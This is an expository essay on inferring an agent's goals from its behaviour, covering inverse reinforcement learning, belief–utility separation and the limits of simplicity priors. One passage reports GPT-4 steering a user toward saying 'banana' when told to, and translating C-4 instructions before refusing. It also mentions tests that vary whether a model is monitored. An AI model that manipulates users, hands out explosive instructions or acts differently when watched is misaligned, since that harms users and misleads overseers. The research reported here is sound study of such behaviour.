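Each move in these experiments yields only an inequality. An agent that chooses at random according to the Boltzmann formula reveals more, because how often it picks each move shows how much better one move is than another. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied such agents and found that observing them in two environments can be enough to infer their goals.

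Suppose a robot with β = 1 goes through the left door 88.1% of the time and then stays in the room behind it. The logarithm of the odds is 2, so going left is worth 2 points more to it than going right. Those points might come from the door, if the right-hand one is stiff, or from the room. The observer swaps the rooms, and the robot now goes left only 26.9% of the time, which gives a logarithm of −1. If D is the advantage of the left door and W is the advantage of the room that was originally behind it, then

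D + W = 2 and D − W = −1

so D is 0.5 and W is 1.5. Most of the attraction was the room.

Cao and colleagues show how much one environment leaves open in general. For any policy in which every move has some chance, and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, this reward function would produce the policy:

reward(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that a leads to)

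Here π(a | s) is the probability of move *a* in state *s*, and *v* gives the long-run values of the states, which the policy doesn't reveal. A grid with 100 squares and four moves has 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent frequencies, so 100 numbers remain undetermined. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar had already published a result of this kind in 2002.

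Two environments give 400 equations in 200 unknown values, because the rewards must be the same in both. If the environments differ enough, the equations fix the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. They also fix the scale, but only because Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows β.

The observer can instead keep the rooms and doors as they are and change how much the future counts, for example by making each run more likely to end after every step. The agent then has less reason to care about distant rewards.

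Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a condition for "differ enough" that an observer can check before running the experiment. The observer writes the equations as a matrix and counts how many are independent. For a grid of 100 squares, the count must be 199, one fewer than the number of unknowns, because no experiment can detect the added constant. The condition held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments they tried, each with 18 states and five moves. It also held for two versions of a 10 by 10 grid in which the agent's steps went astray at different rates.

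Two environments can pass this test and still be a poor choice. Suppose the observer swaps the rooms behind the doors on a random 10% of runs, and the robot knows this probability but not whether the rooms are swapped on a given run. The second equation becomes D + 0.8W. An error of 0.1 in the difference between the two logarithms produces an error of 0.5 in W, ten times as large as with a complete swap. Cao and colleagues make the same point in general terms. An observer with a limited number of trials should therefore look for environments that differ as much as possible.

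Some rewards stay hidden however many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable that the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A robot might hate rain, but if none of its moves affects whether it rains, its dislike never affects what it does. An observer who could build any environment could test for the dislike by giving the robot a switch that stops the rain.

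The observer may not need to identify the agent's rewards fully to predict its policy in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which every reward function that fits the first environments leads to the right policy in a new one. In a grid with wind, seeing the agent's policy under four wind patterns was enough to work out its policy under others, although its rewards remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, two environments gave only 552 independent equations, while identifying the rewards required 799. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same two environments were enough to identify it exactly.

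All these results require the reward to depend only on the state and the move, not on where the move leads. Without that restriction, one could add a bonus for entering each room and subtract it at the next step, adjusting for the delay. In 1999, Ng and colleagues showed that such a change, known as potential shaping, leaves the best policies the same in every environment with the same discount factor, so the observer could not detect it by rearranging rooms or walls.

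### Where a wrong guess would cost most

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which acting on current beliefs about the agent's goal would lose the most reward. Trying instead to rule out as many reward functions as possible can waste trials on differences that never matter.

Suppose the observer thinks the robot is equally likely to want the parcel or the charger, and that getting the right item is worth 1. If both items are behind the same door, the observer can choose that door for the robot and lose nothing. If they are behind different doors, either choice has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 0.5. The observer should therefore watch the robot choose between different doors. Choosing contexts by expected loss also avoids impossible mazes, where neither item can be reached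 and so no choice is worse than another.

The researchers tried the method on a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The simulated expert headed for the nearest goal and avoided the lava. The learner could move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava. After three mazes, with two runs in each, the learner had found all three goals and the lava strips. A learner that kept using one maze found only the nearest goal. Another that placed obstacles at random also missed some goals, and some of its mazes were impossible to solve.

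The results were less clear for continuous movement. The researchers gave each learner 50 demonstrations of a task, had it infer the rewards, and trained a new policy on them in environments where it had never seen the expert. A score of 100 means that the policy did as well as the expert, and 0 means that it did no better than random moves:

| Task | Environments chosen adaptively | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
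|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

In the last three tasks, the researchers varied the bodies of simulated robots and the gravity acting on them. Using several environments helped with all three, but adaptive choice beat random choice only in the maze and with the swimmer. The differences for the other two robots were within the margin of error. A program that copied the expert's moves scored 130 with the swimmer, so inferring a goal isn't always the best way to reproduce behaviour.

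Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a guarantee. Their learner first goes through every available environment in turn, because it needs a rough estimate of the rewards to predict which environments will be informative. For example, a gamble with a 45% chance of the best state is a good test of a state worth about 0.45 but not of one worth 0.9. Once its estimate is good enough, the learner chooses the environment whose best policy depends most on the most uncertain parts of the reward.

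They prove that the loss from acting on the estimate in the worst available environment then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds roughly halves it. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how randomly the expert chooses. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this model.

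The same idea works when the observer asks people to choose between plans. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that learns how its user weighs the length of a route against the kinds of ground it crosses. The program samples several sets of weights that the user might have and works out the best route for each. It then shows the user the two routes whose comparison should be most informative. If no pair of routes on the current map would reveal much, it can change the map, for instance by turning grass into gravel. The program needed fewer questions than earlier methods to identify the user's weights.

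### Giving the agent the outcome for free

A reward function shows what an agent values, but the observer may also want to know why it made a particular move. If a parcel and a lamp are behind the same door, a robot that goes through it gets both, so the move doesn't show which one it wanted. The observer can then give the robot the parcel whichever door it chooses, as with the mouse whose cheese no longer depended on its position, and see whether it still prefers one door.

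*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases a definition of intention on this test. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to produce that outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

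By this definition, an agent intends the means as well as the end. A robot that buys beans to make coffee intends to have the beans, because it would skip the shop if it already had some. To tell the means from the end, the observer has to supply each one separately. The robot still makes coffee if it is given beans, but it doesn't buy beans if it is given coffee, so it wanted the beans only for the coffee. A robot that collected beans for their own sake would still collect them. The coffee may itself be a means to something the observer hasn't thought of, such as a tip.

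The test can miss a reason if the agent has several. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3. If she gets the tax reduction without donating, the other two benefits are still worth 4, so she still gives. She stops only when she gets at least two of the benefits without donating. The observer therefore has to supply combinations of outcomes and look for the smallest sets that change her choice. Ten possible outcomes form 1,023 combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every combination is usually impractical.

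The test provably identifies an agent's real reasons if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its policy only when doing so benefits it. Without the second condition, an agent might switch between two equally good moves for no reason, and the test would detect an intention that wasn't there.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed when the user suggested a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. By their definition, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

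The test went wrong in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think it may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than supply the outcome, just as the snails on the restaurant menu did more than add an option. A useful control would be a request that named the explosive without saying the user already knew how to make it.

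An observer can also make a suspected means useless and see whether the agent still pursues it. When Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between GPT-OSS-20B and its goal, the model picked up the key in every run. With no door, the key was useless, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. It therefore collected the key mostly, but not entirely, as a means. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) applies this approach to language models working on realistic office tasks. Its tests come in matched versions that differ in one respect, such as whether a questionable action would help with the task, whether anyone is monitoring the model, or whether the model can do the task honestly.

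### What these methods take for granted

Amin and Singh's results depend on strong assumptions, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models satisfy them. One assumption is that the agent always makes the best move for its goal. In the search by gambles, for instance, a single careless move at the 50% gamble would place a state worth 0.1 in the upper half of the scale, and no later gamble would correct the error.

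The observer also needs the right list of states. If the robot wants the parcel only when the lamp is lit, and the list includes whether it has the parcel but not whether the lamp is lit, the experiments will contradict one another. The warning sign is that only a constant reward function still fits. Even a correct list may not be enough, because some tasks can't be expressed as a reward function, as Rolland and colleagues note. For example, assigning one reward to each room can't describe a robot that wants to visit every room once.

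The goal must also stay the same from one environment to the next. Shehab and colleagues point out that if rewards can change over time, every step adds new ambiguity. They therefore look for the reward function that changes the fewest times while still explaining the agent's policy. That is reasonable for an agent whose tastes rarely change, but it would miss a change that did not affect the agent's moves.

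Finally, the agent has to understand each new environment. Suppose the robot with two doors doesn't notice that the observer has swapped the rooms, and goes left 88.1% of the time as before. The equations become D + W = 2 and D − W = 2, so D is 2 and W is 0. The observer will conclude that the robot likes the left door and doesn't care what is behind it.

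## Can goals be told apart from beliefs?

The robot that failed to notice the swapped rooms misled the observer because its moves depended on where it thought the rooms were. An agent's moves depend on its goal and on its world model, which is its beliefs about what its moves would do. An observer who sees only the moves can often explain them equally well by assuming a different goal and different beliefs to match.

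### Labels and glass doors

The earlier robot with two labelled doors could come in two versions. One wants the parcel and reads the labels correctly. The other wants the charger but takes the parcel's label to mean "charger" and the charger's label to mean "parcel".

| Arrangement | Wants the parcel, reads correctly | Wants the charger, reads swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the left | left | left |
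| Both on the right | right | right |
| Parcel left, charger right | left | left |
| Parcel right, charger left | right | right |

There are no other arrangements, so further trials of this kind can't tell the two apart. The earlier trials distinguished a parcel-seeker from a charger-seeker only because we assumed the robot read the labels correctly.

The observer can replace the doors with glass ones and take the labels off. With the items behind different doors, one trial with labels and one with glass distinguish all four combinations of goal and reading:

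| Robot | Labelled doors | Glass doors |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the parcel, reads correctly | goes to the parcel | goes to the parcel |
| Wants the charger, reads swapped | goes to the parcel | goes to the charger |
| Wants the parcel, reads swapped | goes to the charger | goes to the parcel |
| Wants the charger, reads correctly | goes to the charger | goes to the charger |

This test assumes that the robot can recognise both items by sight and that seeing them does not change what it wants. If it also mistakes parcels for chargers when it sees them, it will go to the parcel again. A robot with a memory might discover its mistake after a few trials, when the item it fetched failed to charge it. But if the observer resets the robot before every trial to repeat a context exactly, the reset also erases what the robot has learned.

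### Probabilities and stakes

Beliefs can also come in degrees. Suppose the observer offers two robots bets on tomorrow's weather, each paying *x* tokens if it is dry and *y* tokens if it rains. Both robots choose the bet with the highest expected value, but a token is worth more to Robot A on dry days, perhaps because it can go out and spend tokens then.

| | Chance of dry weather | Worth of a token if dry | Worth of a token if wet | Value of the bet |
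|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | x + y/2 |
| Robot B | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | x + y/2 |

The robots agree on the value of every bet, so they make the same choices. Random choice doesn't help tell them apart, because the Boltzmann formula would give them the same choice frequencies.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the general form. Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state *s*, such as dry weather, and let uₛ be the utility of a prize in that state. For any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero,

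p(s) × uₛ = q(s) × (p(s)/q(s)) × uₛ

Choices between bets determine only the product of how likely the agent thinks each outcome is and how much it has at stake in that outcome. The observer can therefore attribute almost any beliefs to the agent and adjust the stakes to compensate.

The same choice can fit very different beliefs, depending on what the agent values. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and can enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference means she gives him a 10% chance.

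### Savage's unique probability

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have shown how to infer beliefs from choices. He listed conditions on a person's choices between bets and proved that anyone whose choices satisfy them chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for each event.

Two of Savage's conditions are meant to stop the value of prizes from depending on events. The agent must rank prizes in the same order whatever happens, and the event it prefers to bet on must not depend on the prize. Robot A satisfies both conditions even though a token is worth twice as much to it in dry weather, because it always prefers more tokens to fewer and would always rather bet on dry weather.

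Savage's probability is unique only if we also assume that a prize has the same utility in every state. For Robot A, this assumption gives a 2/3 chance of dry weather, although the robot believes the chance is 1/2. No choice between the bets could reveal the error. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that Savage's probabilities don't give Bayesian statistics a foundation in behaviour.

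The probability an observer infers can even depend on the choice of currency. Baccelli adapts an example from Schervish and colleagues, here put in euros and dollars. Someone is indifferent between winning €1 if an event happens and €1 if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a euro is worth the same to them either way will infer a probability of 1/2. Now suppose a euro buys one dollar if the event happens and only 50 cents if it doesn't. The same person is then indifferent between $1 if it happens and 50 cents if it doesn't, so an observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to them either way will infer a probability of 1/3.

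Savage discussed the difficulty in letters with the economist Robert Aumann. Tsakas reports that Savage conceded the problem was serious but was willing to tolerate it because there was no better theory.

### Hypothetical odds and real influence

One response is to collect hypothetical choices as well as real ones. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the preferences that the agent would have if the states had specified probabilities, and requires them to be consistent with its actual preferences. If both robots had to choose as though dry weather had a probability of 1/2, Robot A would still value a dry-day token at two wet-day tokens, while Robot B would value them equally. The observer can then use these relative values to infer each robot's beliefs from its real bets.

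*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique answer, though a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does. Hypothetical choices are also a problem for an observer of a black box, because the robot makes no move in a situation it only imagines. The observer would have to ask it what it would do and trust the answer.

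The economist Drèze looked instead at agents that can influence events. For example, the robots could have a switch that makes rain less likely, and each could hold a bet on the weather. Robot A has no reason to touch the switch if its bet pays one token in dry weather and two in wet weather, because the winnings are worth 2 to it either way. Robot B is indifferent to the switch when its bet pays the same in both. The observer can learn a robot's stakes by finding the bet that makes it indifferent, without knowing how effective the robot thinks the switch is.

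A robot might also like dry weather for its own sake. If that is worth *c* to Robot A, it becomes indifferent when y = 2x + c. The observer then needs two such bets to work out the relative worth of the tokens from how much *y* has to rise, when *x* rises by one, to keep the robot indifferent. In both cases, using the switch must not itself make the robot worse off or change what a token is worth in each kind of weather.

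Many events are beyond an agent's influence, but new information about them can partly substitute for influence in separating the agent's beliefs from its goals. Drèze imagines a sailor who is about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. The sailor may cross safely, suffer minor damage in the storm or lose the mast in it. Taking on a volunteer crew changes the odds between minor damage and losing the mast, but not the chance of meeting the storm. Tomorrow's forecast will change the sailor's estimate of that chance. Preferences about the crew or about bets tied to the forecast would each leave some of the stakes undetermined, but together they are enough to separate the sailor's probabilities from the stakes.

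Baccelli disputes the common view that observers can identify an agent's beliefs only if the agent has some influence. Suppose a cautious robot thinks the chance of dry weather is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet using the chance in that range that makes the bet worth least. It uses 40% for bets that leave it better off in dry weather and 60% for bets that leave it better off in wet weather. It switches between the two where both outcomes are equally valuable, and that point depends on the relative value of the tokens. If a bet pays x tokens in one kind of weather and y in the other, the switch comes at y = 2x when the tokens are worth 2 and 1 respectively, and at y = x when they are worth the same. The argument assumes that the stakes don't depend on which bet the robot holds, and it doesn't help with agents like Robots A and B, which maximise ordinary expected utility.

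### Radical interpretation

The same trade-off arises in what philosophers call radical interpretation, the task of understanding another person from scratch. Donald Davidson applied it to language in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), arguing that an interpreter doesn't start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together. If a robot prints "charger" whenever it sees a parcel, it may be mistaken about what it sees, or it may use the word to mean "parcel".

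Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in situations that never arise. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposes six principles, two of which bear directly on goals and beliefs:

- **Rationalization:** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions should have the highest expected utility of those available to him.
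- **Charity:** Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, by the interpreter's lights. In its crude form, this means attributing the interpreter's own beliefs and desires to him wherever possible.

Lewis prefers a version of charity that allows for different experiences. One method of learning should lead approximately from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. Likewise, one set of basic values should lead approximately to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's desires given his.

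The two robots with labelled doors both satisfy the first principle. Crude charity favours the one with true beliefs, which wants the parcel. Under Lewis's version, the answer depends on the robot's history. If it has always worked where the labels were accurate, it should have learned to read them correctly. If it learned to read them in a warehouse where they were all swapped, it should have learned the swapped reading, and the same moves are then evidence that it wants the charger. Similarly, charity favours Robot A's beliefs if half the days in the weather robot's experience were dry, and Robot B's if two thirds were. Charity can therefore settle both cases, but only for an observer who knows what evidence the agent has had.

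Charity is less useful for inferring desires. Lewis accepts that training can change someone's basic values as well as their method of learning, and that Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. A robot's designers may have given it values quite unlike ours, so we can't learn whether it wants the parcel or the charger by asking what we would want in its place.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, doubt that even an interpreter who knows all the physical facts could work out what a person believes and desires. Three charitable interpreters with different beliefs, desires and evidence will probably interpret the same person in three different ways. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also argue that any method based on decision theory's existing theorems has at least one of three faults: it leaves more than one interpretation open, it doesn't apply to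 ordinary people, or it needs information that the interpreter can't have. For example, the theorems start from preferences, but a preference for tea over coffee is already a state of mind, and the interpreter sees only someone's hand moving towards a cup.

In Robert Williams's "bubble" interpretations, an agent thinks events beyond its immediate surroundings are very unlikely and doesn't care about them. On such an interpretation, a delivery robot might care only about the corridor it is in. Its moves alone may not rule out this interpretation, but Lewis's version of charity counts against it if the robot has had plenty of evidence of a world outside the corridor.

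In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not the only one of his kind. An observer can likewise reason that if other robots of the same make read labels correctly, this one probably does too.

### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions*, worked out what an observer can infer from an agent's actions when the agent has complete knowledge of its surroundings and when it doesn't. When it does, the observer has only its goal and its next moves to infer. In one example, an agent walks from point A to point D on a map of nine points. If we assume it always takes a shortest route to a single destination, it must be heading for D, G or I. If we assume only that it takes no pointless steps, E, F and H are also possible.

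When the agent's knowledge is incomplete, the observer has to infer its beliefs too. We can picture another of Lang's examples as a robot with two lamps, X and Y. The robot can flip either switch, look at Y, or check whether both lamps are on, but it can't look at X by itself. Suppose we know that it wants X on, and we see it begin by flipping Y. One explanation is that it believed Y was off and flipped it so that checking whether both lamps are on would show whether X is on.

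If we know neither the goal nor the beliefs, we can infer only which pairs of them fit. Suppose the robot looks at Y, finds it on, and then flips X. These are some of the pairs that Lang lists:

| What the robot knew at first | What it wants |
|---|---|
| X was on | X off and Y on |
| X was off | both lamps on |
| The lamps were both on or both off | X off |
| Exactly one lamp was on | X on |

The same two actions therefore fit opposite goals for X, even though Lang's assumptions favor the observer. The robot's knowledge may be incomplete but is never wrong, and the observer knows what the robot has seen. A robot that swapped the labels when reading them would violate the first assumption. However, Lang's observer can only watch, and so cannot tell the robot where the lamps are and start again.

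### Reading beliefs about causes

Suppose a robot ignores a button beside a closed door. The robot may not want the door open, or it may not know that the button opens the door. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) show how to infer an agent's beliefs about what causes what from its preferences between interventions, actions that set part of the world to a chosen value.

The observer could offer to press the button, or to press the button and also open the door. If the robot thinks that the button opens the door, the second offer adds nothing, so it should be indifferent:

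do[button = pressed] ~ do[button = pressed, door = open]

The symbol ~ means indifference. If the robot prefers the second offer, it must think pressing the button won't open the door. Halpern and Piermont also allow conditional actions, such as "if the light is on, press the button". They state five conditions on preferences, including that setting something to the value it already has changes nothing, and that nothing causes itself, either directly or through other things. They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if the agent can be described as maximising expected utility with some causal model. A causal model is a set of rules for how each part of the world depends on the others.

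But a robot that doesn't care about the door will be indifferent too. It will be just as happy if the observer presses the button and holds the door shut. Halpern and Piermont prove that the preferences identify the causal model uniquely only if, for each intervention, exactly one value of every other variable makes no difference when added. Here, either adding "open" or adding "shut" must make no difference, but not both. An observer can learn what an agent believes about a part of the world only if the agent cares about that part. Giving the robot a token whenever the door is open could make it care about the door.

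The result covers single decisions, not plans with several steps. It also assumes that the agent is sure of the causal rules and uncertain only about outside conditions, such as the weather. The agent's preferences still don't determine the probabilities it assigns to those conditions, because the utilities in the model can depend on the weather. Changing the probability of rain and adjusting the utilities to compensate would leave every preference the same.

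### Varying information and stakes separately

The observer can begin by giving the agent evidence that leaves little doubt about its beliefs. Glass doors do this for the location of the parcel. For the weather bets, the observer could put the robots in a yard and show them that a sprinkler will come on only if a fair coin lands heads. Both robots will then give dry conditions a probability of 1/2. Assuming they care only about staying dry and not about where the water comes from, Robot A will still be indifferent between one token if dry and two if wet, while Robot B will be indifferent between one token if dry and one if wet.

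After measuring the stakes, the observer can hold them fixed and vary the evidence. If the robot goes to the parcel when the doors are glass, its choices between labelled doors show how it reads the labels. If a token is worth twice as much to Robot A in dry weather, its bets on tomorrow's real weather show that it thinks the chance of rain is 1/2. This works only if new information changes what the agent believes but not what it wants. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that under such conditions an observer can identify both beliefs and stakes from how often an agent makes each choice with two sources of information, one more informative than the other. Measuring those frequencies requires many repetitions, which may be impossible for a single event such as the husband's recovery.

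Tsakas's method needs less data. It adds a second uncertain fact, called a proxy, that the agent doesn't care about once it knows the outcome that matters. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial where he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The observer offers his wife bets on which one he got, some paying only if he recovers and others only if he stays paralysed. Within each kind of bet, a dollar has the same value to her whichever treatment he got, so her choices reveal her beliefs.

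Suppose these bets show that she thinks there is an 80% chance he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Let *r* be her overall probability that he will recover. Since she knows that the chance of getting the drug is 50%,

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

so *r* is 0.25. Her beliefs about the four possibilities must then be:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% |
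| Placebo | 5% | 45% |

If he gets the placebo, she gives him a 5 in 50, or 10%, chance of recovering. A placebo shouldn't affect his chances, so this is also what she believed before the trial. Given that belief, her indifference about the insurance implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he doesn't.

The calculation works only if she thinks the drug makes a difference, since otherwise the two conditional chances would be equal and any value of *r* would fit. Her choices can test this condition if the other assumptions hold, but they can't confirm that she believes the stated 50%, that she thinks the placebo is irrelevant to his recovery, or that she doesn't care which treatment he had once she knows the result. If the drug had unpleasant side effects, she might care whether he had taken it even after he recovered, and the observer would need a different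 proxy. Tsakas argues that an observer can usually find a proxy for which these assumptions are easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

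## Can goals be told apart from mistakes?

Tsakas's observer could work out what a dollar was worth to the wife only by assuming that she takes the bet that is better by her own standards. But people sometimes misjudge odds, give in to temptation or run out of time, and an observer who overlooks this will mistake their errors for goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how well the agent chooses. They call whatever turns a goal into moves a planner. It includes the agent's skill as well as its errors and biases. If R is the agent's reward function, p its planner and π its policy, then

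p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π and must infer both the planner p and the reward function R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and the environment fully, so further trials would provide no new information.

### A robot that always picks its worst option

Two versions of the robot face two labelled doors. Both read the labels correctly and know they will get whatever is behind the door they choose.

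| Robot | Score for the parcel | Score for the charger | Option it picks | Move when the items are apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent parcel-seeker | 1 | 0 | highest score | goes to the parcel |
| Incompetent parcel-avoider | −1 | 0 | lowest score | goes to the parcel |

The second robot, the avoider, dislikes parcels but gets one every time because it always picks what is worst for it. No change of context distinguishes it from the seeker, which likes parcels and picks what is best for it. Each outcome's score for the avoider is minus its score for the seeker, so the avoider's worst option is always the seeker's best, whether the observer adds a third door, moves the walls or offers gambles. If the observer hands over the parcel whichever door the robot takes, both robots become indifferent between the doors. Making the doors glass doesn't distinguish them either, because the avoider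 has no false beliefs to correct. The robots also remain indistinguishable if they choose with some randomness, because reversing both the scores and the sign of β in the Boltzmann formula leaves every choice frequency the same.

Amin and Singh's experiments removed every ambiguity except the choice of units, but they relied on an agent that always makes its best move. Without that assumption, a further ambiguity arises that no set of environments can remove.

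### Any goal fits any moves

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. The robot's moves are therefore compatible with any goal, whether reaching lamps, avoiding parcels or something else.

Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

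| Planner | Goal | What the pair implies about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed table, whatever the goal | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and moves by rote |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move it actually makes, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move it actually makes, 0 for any other | It hates everything it does |

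The goal in the second row is the one Rohin Shah used to show that every agent maximises something.

An observer who doesn't know which pair is right might still try to help the robot. Suppose the observer must bring it either the parcel or the charger, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the robot. The worst mistake is to bring an item worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. Always bringing the parcel risks that full loss. Tossing a coin keeps the average loss to at most 1, and no method can guarantee a smaller average loss.

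Armstrong and Mindermann use a general result from Everitt and colleagues, who proved that for any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because the robot's moves are consistent with every reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be.

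Given the shortest program for any pair that fits the policy, we can add a few instructions that apply the planner to the goal, which gives a program for the policy itself. A few more instructions turn that into the rote pair, by making the planner follow the policy whatever the goal is and setting the goal to zero. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and all the added instructions take 200, the rote pair takes at most 1,000,200. Similar steps produce the other two degenerate pairs.

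Reversing a pair adds even less complexity. Putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner turns the competent parcel-seeker into the incompetent parcel-avoider. A person's real goal and planner therefore have almost the same complexity as the opposite goal with the reversed planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a robot that moves by rote needs no time to consult its goal. Limiting only the goal's complexity leaves the rote pair, whose goal is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the other two. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around this by dividing the contexts into two groups and using the rote pair in one and the "wants to do exactly what it does" pair in the other.

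### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, but not that the true pair is longer. For the robot with two doors, "choose the highest score" and "parcel 1, charger 0" may well be the shortest pair.

Small differences in length matter because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. If the rote pair were 20 bits longer than the true one, it would start out about a million times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong answer for people also depends on their conjecture that any account of a person's goals and biases that we would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pairs.

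Armstrong and Mindermann infer from informal evidence that a reasonable account of someone's planner contains a lot of information that isn't in the person's policy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of every such bias. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some study participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has found a simple method of extracting a reasonable account, despite centuries of trying.

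Dividing a person into wants and mistakes might be the shortest way to describe what they do, just as "it wants the parcel" is shorter than a table of 1,024 arrangements. But the person might not recognise the division that gives the shortest description. It might, for example, count a smoker's craving as a goal.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true pair and all other pairs take millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic steps, such as applying a planner to a goal or reversing both, have short programs. But there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language, and even the choice between ordinary ones can change which pair is shorter. If a language has a built-in command for finding the highest score but not the lowest, the competent parcel-seeker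 will probably be a few bits shorter than the avoider, and if it has only the opposite command, a few bits longer.

### A complete table and unlimited computing power

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described the same difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the solver has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open.

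He was interested in machines that would help people by doing better than they could themselves. A perfect model of someone's behaviour only lets a machine imitate them, mistakes included. To do better, it has to discard parts of the behaviour, and it can't use predictive accuracy to choose which ones. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", he wrote. He accepted that a simple error model can be good enough for driving from one place to another, but doubted that it would work for designing a city.

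### Assuming that the agent usually chooses well

The most common reply is to assume a planner. Assuming that the robot always picks its best option rules out the parcel-avoider and the degenerate pairs, except for the one in which the robot's goal is to do exactly what it does. The observer can exclude that one by restricting what goals can be about. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only an observer who assumes nothing. It remains to ask how wrong the assumption can be before the observer infers the wrong goal.

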